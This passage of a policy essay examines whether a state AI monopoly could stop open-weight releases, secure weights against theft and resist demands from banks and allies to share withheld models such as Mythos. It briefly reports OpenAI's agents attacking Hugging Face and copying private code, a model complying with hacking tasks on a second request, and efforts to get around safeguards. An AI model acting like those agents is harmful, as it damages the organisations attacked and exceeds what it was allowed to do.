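Governments can withdraw an AI system quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for an FDA contract, though not necessarily the Elsa contract. The agencies were following an order against a supplier that had displeased the president, and had found no new fault in the model. By April, according to news reports the court cites, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting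 to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

### Buyers and builders

All the agencies except the Energy Department used AI rather than developing it. A buyer can demand speed because the developer has done the basic testing and will share the blame for a failure. A state developer would be the first to see its own model's bad results, and its engineers might insist on more time, though they would have less power to insist than Anthropic had.

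Nearly all the haste also came from one administration, which has not always wanted models released sooner and put export controls on Mythos 5. By contrast, in October 2024 President Biden's White House banned some national-security uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test the riskier ones. Fifteen months later, Hegseth ordered his department to bring all its AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

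A public developer's caution could change just as fast if it depended on executive policy. Congress could make it more durable by writing the testing requirements into law, since Hegseth's board cannot waive a statute.

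## Whether a state monopoly could stop the release of open weights

Nobody can take back model weights once they are online, whereas a new president or Congress can restore a testing rule that an earlier administration waived. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day because every copy ran on computers it controlled. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone can then remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing the official download would have no practical effect because other copies would remain online.

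A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, which is a good reason to want somebody with the power to block or delay a release. But to prevent open release, a state monopoly would have to keep its own weights private and stop anyone else in the country from publishing comparable ones. It would have no authority over developers abroad, and one published copy from any of these sources would be enough to make such weights publicly available.

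### What public developers have published

The organisations that most resemble a public-mission developer have usually published their weights. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face, trained the BLOOM language model on a French state supercomputer so that scientists outside the big companies could study such a model. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by Abu Dhabi's government, released Falcon in 2023. It initially asked larger businesses for a share of their income from the model, but dropped the demand within days. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre did the same for Apertus in September 2025.

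Publishing the models was close to the purpose of these projects. Taxpayers or donors had paid for them, and outside scientists can't check claims about a model they aren't allowed to inspect. Abu Dhabi presumably wanted prestige too. Schneier and Sanders are calling for more public models that are open and transparent.

None of these models was at the frontier. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needed about 6 × 10^24 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released a month earlier, needed about ten times as many, though it calls the figure speculative. The largest Falcon model used less than a fifth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released six months earlier. The Allen Institute advertised its best model of March 2025 as the first fully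 open one to beat two of OpenAI's cheaper models.

These developers therefore never had to choose between openness and safety. Criminals could already get help from a better AI model elsewhere, so publishing a weaker one added very little danger. A state monopoly would own the most capable model in the country and perhaps in the world, and publishing it would give criminals and foreign governments something they couldn't otherwise have. Companies have faced a similar change as their models improved. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's stronger Muse Spark model as available only through the company's own service.

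A government with a monopoly on frontier models would probably keep their weights secret at first, as it does its nuclear weapon designs. But if officials came to think that the world was building on Chinese models because no good American ones were available, they might order their own laboratory to publish its weights. A company might decide against publishing to protect its revenue, but a public laboratory with nothing to sell would not have that reason to hold back.

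### Laws against training and publishing

A government that wanted to be the only frontier developer would find training easier to police than publishing. It could require a licence for any training run above a set size and grant licences only to its own project. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces one popular threshold, 10^26 calculations, from President Biden's executive order of 2023 to California's current law on frontier AI, neither of which required a licence. A data centre big enough for such a run is hard to hide, since the run would occupy about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if each managed 400 trillion calculations a second.

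But a limit of 10^26 would miss the models that matter most. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs have used only about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, and produced open models that trail the frontier by months. An American company could download one and improve it with much less computing than its makers used. To stop that, the government would need either a far lower limit or a ban on improving certain models. The lower limit would bring many more developers under the licensing rules, and the government could hardly enforce the ban against someone working privately.

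Export controls are a second tool. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the largest closed models under export control, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. The rule exempted open weights, and American export law generally does not cover material that is already published. Officials would have to change that exclusion before they could treat posting weights online as an export.

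In the 1990s, the US government used licensing rules to restrict the release of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it before publication. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before a second ruling. In 2001, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

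Model weights look more like the DVD program. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, whereas nobody can read billions of numbers that way. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a ban on publishing them would interfere with that. The free-speech objection is much weaker against a limit on training, since running 30,000 chips is an industrial activity. A monopoly could therefore rely mainly on licences for training, which would avoid the hardest constitutional question, at least for models not yet built.

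Secrecy law would bind the monopoly's own staff. The government can classify information that it owns or controls and prosecute employees who disclose it. Its power over everyone else is narrower and can fail quickly. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, under a law that treats such information as secret no matter who produces it. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

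### American policy and the profits in openness

A White House official told Reuters on 24 November 2026 that US policy under the administration had been "strong support for" open-weight models (*Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, The Straits Times). President Trump and his vice-president had just intervened to help Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models, according to people familiar with the matter.

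The government's review of new models also exempts open ones, at least for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Under an order from June, officials can get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said submission would be voluntary and limited to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. An open model might need a review later if its abilities improved sharply. The exemption gets the risks backwards, since officials can ask a company to restrict a closed model after release but can do nothing about an open one. It makes more sense if the best American open models are well behind the closed ones, as they have been.

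Not every policy explicitly supports open weights. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The accord six companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, so it would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

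Some companies make money from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains when thousands of firms run their own models instead of renting access from two or three developers. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia has brought Mistral, Perplexity and others into a coalition to build open frontier models. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their weights, but gained trust, recognition and users around the world. Companies that are behind their competitors have the most to gain from releasing weights in this way.

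The leaders have the opposite interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that customers can't copy. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the two companies don't open even their older models, in part because they fear distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Dario Amodei also gives a safety reason, warning that a sufficiently capable open model could help someone spread an infectious disease. His reason may be sincere, but it also suits Anthropic, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models are the real target of his proposals to slow the industry.

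The developers whose weights would be most dangerous to publish also profit most from keeping them private, which complicates the public-mission claim. Taking away sales would remove one of the strongest reasons frontier weights have stayed closed, so a public laboratory would need a rule to keep them closed.

### A lead of four to seven months

An American licence would not bind developers abroad. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag was three months.

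AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert, and simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The main simulated network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

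These open models were also cheap to run and had almost no safeguards. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but it complied when the testers asked again.

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may not be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. According to The Decoder, British and American testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI warns that its test networks had no active defenders and that its results do not measure ability in biology or any other field.

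A domestic ban buys time only if a domestic developer would have published before a foreign one. If foreign open models reach today's frontier in F months, and a domestic developer would have published an equally good model in D months, the ban delays public access by F − D months, or not at all if D is larger:

| When a domestic developer would have published | Foreign models 4 months behind | Foreign models 7 months behind | Foreign models 18 months behind |
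|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| After 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 15 months |
| After 6 months | None | 1 month | 12 months |
| After 12 months | None | None | 6 months |

The last column is hypothetical. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories supply nearly all the up-to-date open models, so banning American ones would currently gain very little. The top row applies to the monopoly's own decision. If it did not publish its best model the day it was finished, it would keep that level of ability out of general circulation for perhaps four to seven months.

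The four-month lag could help a good deal in computer security. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model. It would help much less against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine in four months for a disease they haven't seen yet.

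The ban would also take tools away from defenders. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used an open GLM model to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models prevented them from helping. A government could supply such victims with a closed model that had fewer restrictions, but it would have to decide quickly who qualified.

### If foreign developers had no frontier to copy

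The four-month lag reflects conditions in which anyone can pay to use the leading American models. If a monopoly withheld its models completely, foreign developers could no longer distil them. Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones with much less computing power, which could be because they learn a lot from the leaders or because they are efficient. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which would make sense because American models refuse many hacking requests and so provide fewer answers to copy.

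So the lag might well grow under a monopoly, which corresponds to a column further right in the table. But the date when strong open models appear matters more than the lag. If the monopoly is slow and the home frontier stands still for a year, foreign developers would close the gap without copying anything and publish models as strong as the monopoly's. Withholding weights works best for a country that stays ahead, and supporters of a slower public project may not want to promise that.

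If the United States stopped releasing open weights, other governments would also have fewer models to choose from. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the developers of two state-funded Japanese models and of Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, started from Chinese weights. Those governments would have good reason to keep using Chinese weights, and China would have good reason to keep supplying them.

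### China's draft controls

Foreign developers might stop publishing weights for their own reasons. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The parameter limit would affect developers soonest. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above it, including Kimi K3, and none above the computing threshold.

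China's draft export controls are much more lenient toward open weights than they first appear. They exempt technology that is already public and offer "automatic authorization" for open-sourced technology, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Shivam reports that the commerce ministry told the South China Morning Post these licences would be granted immediately on filing, though an analyst the newspaper consulted said the practical meaning was unclear. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

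One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies before making them. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. If so, officials will know about planned open releases in advance, and they could easily tighten a licence that is now granted automatically.

Chinese companies have begun to restrict their models without waiting for a proposed export ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". The security company CrowdStrike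 said in October that hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since Transpacifica attributed an earlier closed release in the spring to company strategy.

Beijing's motives are similarly mixed. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes a ministry spokesperson who wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the planned curbs also cover solar panels, which AI safety can hardly explain. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a pattern since 2017 in which Chinese leaders loosen their grip on technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If that pattern holds, Chinese laboratories will publish most freely while America is well ahead. A slow American monopoly that let China catch up might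 therefore lead to fewer open weights and leave the best models in the hands of two governments.

### Stolen and leaked weights

A monopoly that never published anything could still lose its weights. RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the defence department, proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
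|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 on its security scale and that a developer would need help from national security agencies to get there. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections meant to stop most attackers, but not the best-equipped states. It delayed training in 2026 for fear of theft, which suggests that its staff thought those protections would not be enough. AI is also making attackers more capable. OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face in July, and a criminal gang with a model that capable might belong a level higher on RAND's scale than it did in 2024.

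Model weights are large files, which makes them slower to steal over a network. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 18 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. An employee with physical access could still carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

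Insiders and trusted partners have caused the best-known leaks. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In early 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing.

Public agencies have a poor record of keeping digital secrets. The US National Security Agency built a collection of hacking tools and kept them secret, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some and published them online. In May 2017, attackers used one in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The leak happened even though the agency had the government's best security people and no product to launch. A state AI monopoly would face a similar risk with its model weights, and, like the agency, it could not undo their publication.

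Forethought sets out arguments for and against the view that one project would be easier to protect than several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the state's experts and a larger budget. But foreign governments would want its model more, and might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of staff and buildings, not the number of projects, so one very large laboratory could be as exposed as several small ones. The government could also impose strict security on private companies, which would have strong financial reasons to comply.

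As a rough calculation, if three companies each run a 10 percent risk of theft in a year, and the risks are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them loses its weights. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 27 percent. The assumption of independence favors the monopoly, because a spy who finds a way into one company may be able to use it on the next, and the companies' combined risk would then be closer to 10 percent.

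Forethought expects a single project to keep out more of the less capable thieves, but China, which is highly skilled and would have even more reason to try, might be as able to steal the model as before. This should still help prevent the release of open weights, because a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to keep a stolen model to itself, whereas a criminal or an idealistic employee might publish it. A monopoly that reached RAND's third security level could stop many of the people who would publish the weights, even if it couldn't stop a state from stealing the model to compete with it.

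## Demands to share a withheld model with citizens, industry and allies

Even if a government prevents theft of its model, banks, companies and allies that know what the withheld model can do will have good reasons to ask for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of how long a developer can refuse such requests.

### The queue for Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared a release would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, made up of its launch partners and more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. It also gave them up to $100 million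 in credits to use the model. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a few members of a private online forum gained access without permission on the first day.

Banks that had been left out soon wanted access. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank with access that Anthropic had named (Reuters, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said every institution should have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises German banks, said they would have to use Mythos to find out which of their weaknesses it would expose. He wanted European governments to ask "the company — or rather the United States" for access (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank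 says*).

Theurer was right about where the decision lay. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations in April, the White House objected on security grounds. Some officials also feared that serving more users would leave too little computing power for the government (Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*). But on 12 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister that her government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks (Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*). Even American agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear directions for obtaining Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

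On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). They reportedly included Samsung and NATO, and the company had also agreed to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, but with safeguards that block dangerous work.

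On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for all customers to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government had reportedly learned that a South Korean telecoms company with suspected Chinese ties had received Mythos, and Amazon and the National Security Agency had warned that users might get around Fable's safeguards (Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

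Some early partners, including Cisco, kept the preview, but ENISA lost access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that allied officials were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and by 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

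The number of approved organisations grew fourfold in eight weeks, and the public got a weakened version after nine weeks. Outside pressure can't explain all of this, because Anthropic had always intended to widen access and had commercial reasons to do so. It also hasn't met these demands in full. In late November, nearly eight months after the first announcement, only vetted organisations could use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

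Anthropic now mainly withholds use of its models with their safeguards off, rather than one exceptional model. On one of the company's hacking tests, Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, scores 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

### Astra and Argon

OpenAI and Google also began with restricted access, but for less time:

| Model | First users | Wider release | What stayed restricted |
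|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | About 50 organisations, from 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Hacking and some biology work |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, from 3 September | Planned for the following days, to paying users | Advanced hacking work |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security partners, from 30 September | Mid-October, to paying users | Any use by people on free plans |

The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra before Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). An ally that one company turns away can try another, which it couldn't do under a state monopoly.

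Google vetted Argon's first users and forbade them to share or resell their access (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Two weeks later it opened the model to developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). OpenAI withheld more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders are also less likely to want a model that doesn't stay within its limits.

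### Atomic knowledge, 1946 to 1958

Governments have resisted such demands for much longer than this. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of reactors and bomb materials and made almost all knowledge about them secret, even from Britain.

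In January 1947 a handful of British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, led the work, and Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, helped by spies including Klaus Fuchs, who had been part of the British team at Los Alamos. The secrecy law had therefore kept out an ally after an adversary already had much of the information. But the Fuchs case also gave Congress a fair reason to doubt British security.

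American companies got access next. The 1946 Act barred them from owning reactors, while Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations. Supporters of changing the law argued that the United States would lose its lead in a new industry. A second Act in 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under licence and allowed civilian cooperation with other countries, but kept weapon designs secret.

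The United States had refused to share its nuclear weapon designs with Britain, which developed its own and exploded a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, a month earlier had made Washington more eager for scientific allies. In July 1958 Congress in effect rewarded Britain's work by allowing the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" by itself. Britain qualified and signed an agreement at once. France did not qualify, and tested its own bomb in 1960.

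The United States withheld nuclear information from industry for eight years and from its closest ally for twelve. Withholding an AI model might not last as long, because anyone with a copy needs only chips to run it, while a country with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

### GPS, 1990 to 2000

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a closer match for a model used over the internet, because its owner runs it and can change what each group of users receives. American military satellites broadcast time signals, and a receiver works out its position from how long they take to arrive. From 1990 the military deliberately disturbed the timing of the civilian signal, which could make a user's calculated position wrong by about 100 metres, and kept an accurate, encrypted signal for itself. It switched the disturbance off during the Gulf War because many of its own troops were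 using civilian receivers.

Other taxpayer-funded agencies worked out how to undo the error that the government was deliberately adding to the GPS signal. A station that knows its exact location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. If GPS puts the station 70 metres too far east, it will put nearby ships roughly 70 metres too far east, and they can subtract the error. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections to ships, which brought the error below 10 metres, and the Federal Aviation Administration was building a similar system for aircraft.

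President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region. Civilian receivers became about ten times as accurate overnight. European governments still built their own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could have degraded the signals again at any time.

Like the civilian GPS signal, Fable 5 is a deliberately weakened version of a more powerful system. A jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, is comparable to the Coast Guard's corrections to that signal. But the corrections removed the whole error for everyone nearby, while Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities in general.

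### Which demands are hardest for a state to refuse

The argument that taxpayers paid for the model applies mainly to a public developer. Anthropic can tell a bank that asks for Mythos that investors funded it, but a national laboratory can't give citizens that answer. American practice supports public access to other government-funded work, since the federal government has no copyright in its employees' work, and in 2022 the White House told agencies to make the research papers they fund free to read. Secrecy law would override both practices, so citizens who made this argument would probably get a weakened version of the model and not the weights.

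**Defenders need the model.** Anthropic accepted this argument from the start, and a government would find it even harder to reject from its own citizens. Banks warned Bessent that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems exposed (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). One of those systems, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. If hackers broke into a bank through a flaw that the state's model could have found, voters would blame the government for withholding the model. Foreign defenders have a weaker claim on a state. Glasswing had reached more than 15 countries by June, but after the ban the government readmitted American institutions first.

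**Firms abroad will fill the gap.** In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A company that waits can lose customers to them, but a public developer with no sales should be much less worried. The rest of the government would still have reason to care, because it depends on taxes from companies that use AI. A similar argument helped open nuclear power to industry in 1954. The Cairo Review adds that each new American power over releases makes Chinese open models more attractive to foreign users, and the best open models are only four to seven months behind.

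**Allies will build their own.** A state that turns an ally away may damage a military alliance, whereas a company loses a customer. When Mythos was still closed to the EU, Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not depend on private companies or on decisions taken elsewhere to understand its own weaknesses (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Building a rival model is expensive, and with computing bills as large as Anthropic's, most allies could compete only by pooling their money. But they might have the expertise, because the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, who could take their knowledge home as Penney did.

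A public developer would therefore face less pressure from lost sales and more from citizens and allies. It could refuse their demands for longer than a company could, because it can make sharing the model a crime.

### Tiered access and shared benefits

One answer is to give different people different amounts of the model. In Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly. Its arrangement has four levels:

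| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| Vetted operators of critical systems | Mythos itself |
| Verified security teams | Weaker models with fewer safeguards, and later some Mythos abilities |
| Customers of security products | Repairs or alerts that Mythos produces in the background |
| Everyone else | Fable, which blocks dangerous work |

A hospital at the third level could have its software repaired without being able to use Mythos to create an attack. This meets most of the defenders' argument at fairly low risk. Some risk remains because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. Wider access to the model would do little to help an organisation that can't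 keep up with the repairs.

Tiered access doesn't satisfy an ally that wants a say in the decisions. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would share the project's profits and ban frontier training outside it.

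Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any release, but would need the support of at least five other founders to approve one. Allies would gain the power to block a release but not to demand one. This would suit people who want dangerous models withheld, but only partly satisfy a country that wants to use them.

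Countries outside the project would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and from large training runs of their own. In return they would get 10 percent of the profits, the right to buy access to models the project had opened, and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. MacAskill would divide half of the 10 percent equally and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, each would get about $260 million plus its population share. India would get about $9 billion in total. This might persuade a country that could never afford a frontier model, but it would be a weak incentive for China.

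MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that allies would threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the company that European countries created to compete with Boeing. He presents the plan as tentative and has become more doubtful since he first wrote it. One reason, which bears directly on the case for a public developer, is that he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

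### Capabilities that the public cannot inspect

If a developer refuses to share a model, outsiders have to rely on its own account of the model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, was among those who speculated that Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because it was short of computing power. Banks and governments without access could not easily check this, and citizens would have the same difficulty if a state laboratory called its model too dangerous to show them.

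Those with access to a withheld model also gain a tool they may prefer not to share. Reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. Spies can use a weakness only until the network's owner fixes it. If an intelligence service had first claim on the model, it would therefore have a reason to delay sharing it with defenders. Weaknesses kept secret can also leak and cause harm, as in the WannaCry attack, which used a leaked NSA exploit.

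Officials can also use secrecy to protect themselves. British ministers hid the cost of their bomb from Parliament. In 1947 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned the full extent of those experiments only in the 1990s.

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of abuse through the 1946 Act, which set up a joint committee of both houses and required the commission to keep it fully informed. This gave Congress more access to the commission than any legislature now has to a frontier developer. But the committee became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An independent safety office at a state AI laboratory would also need the power to tell the public when the laboratory was keeping something secret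 to protect itself rather than the country.
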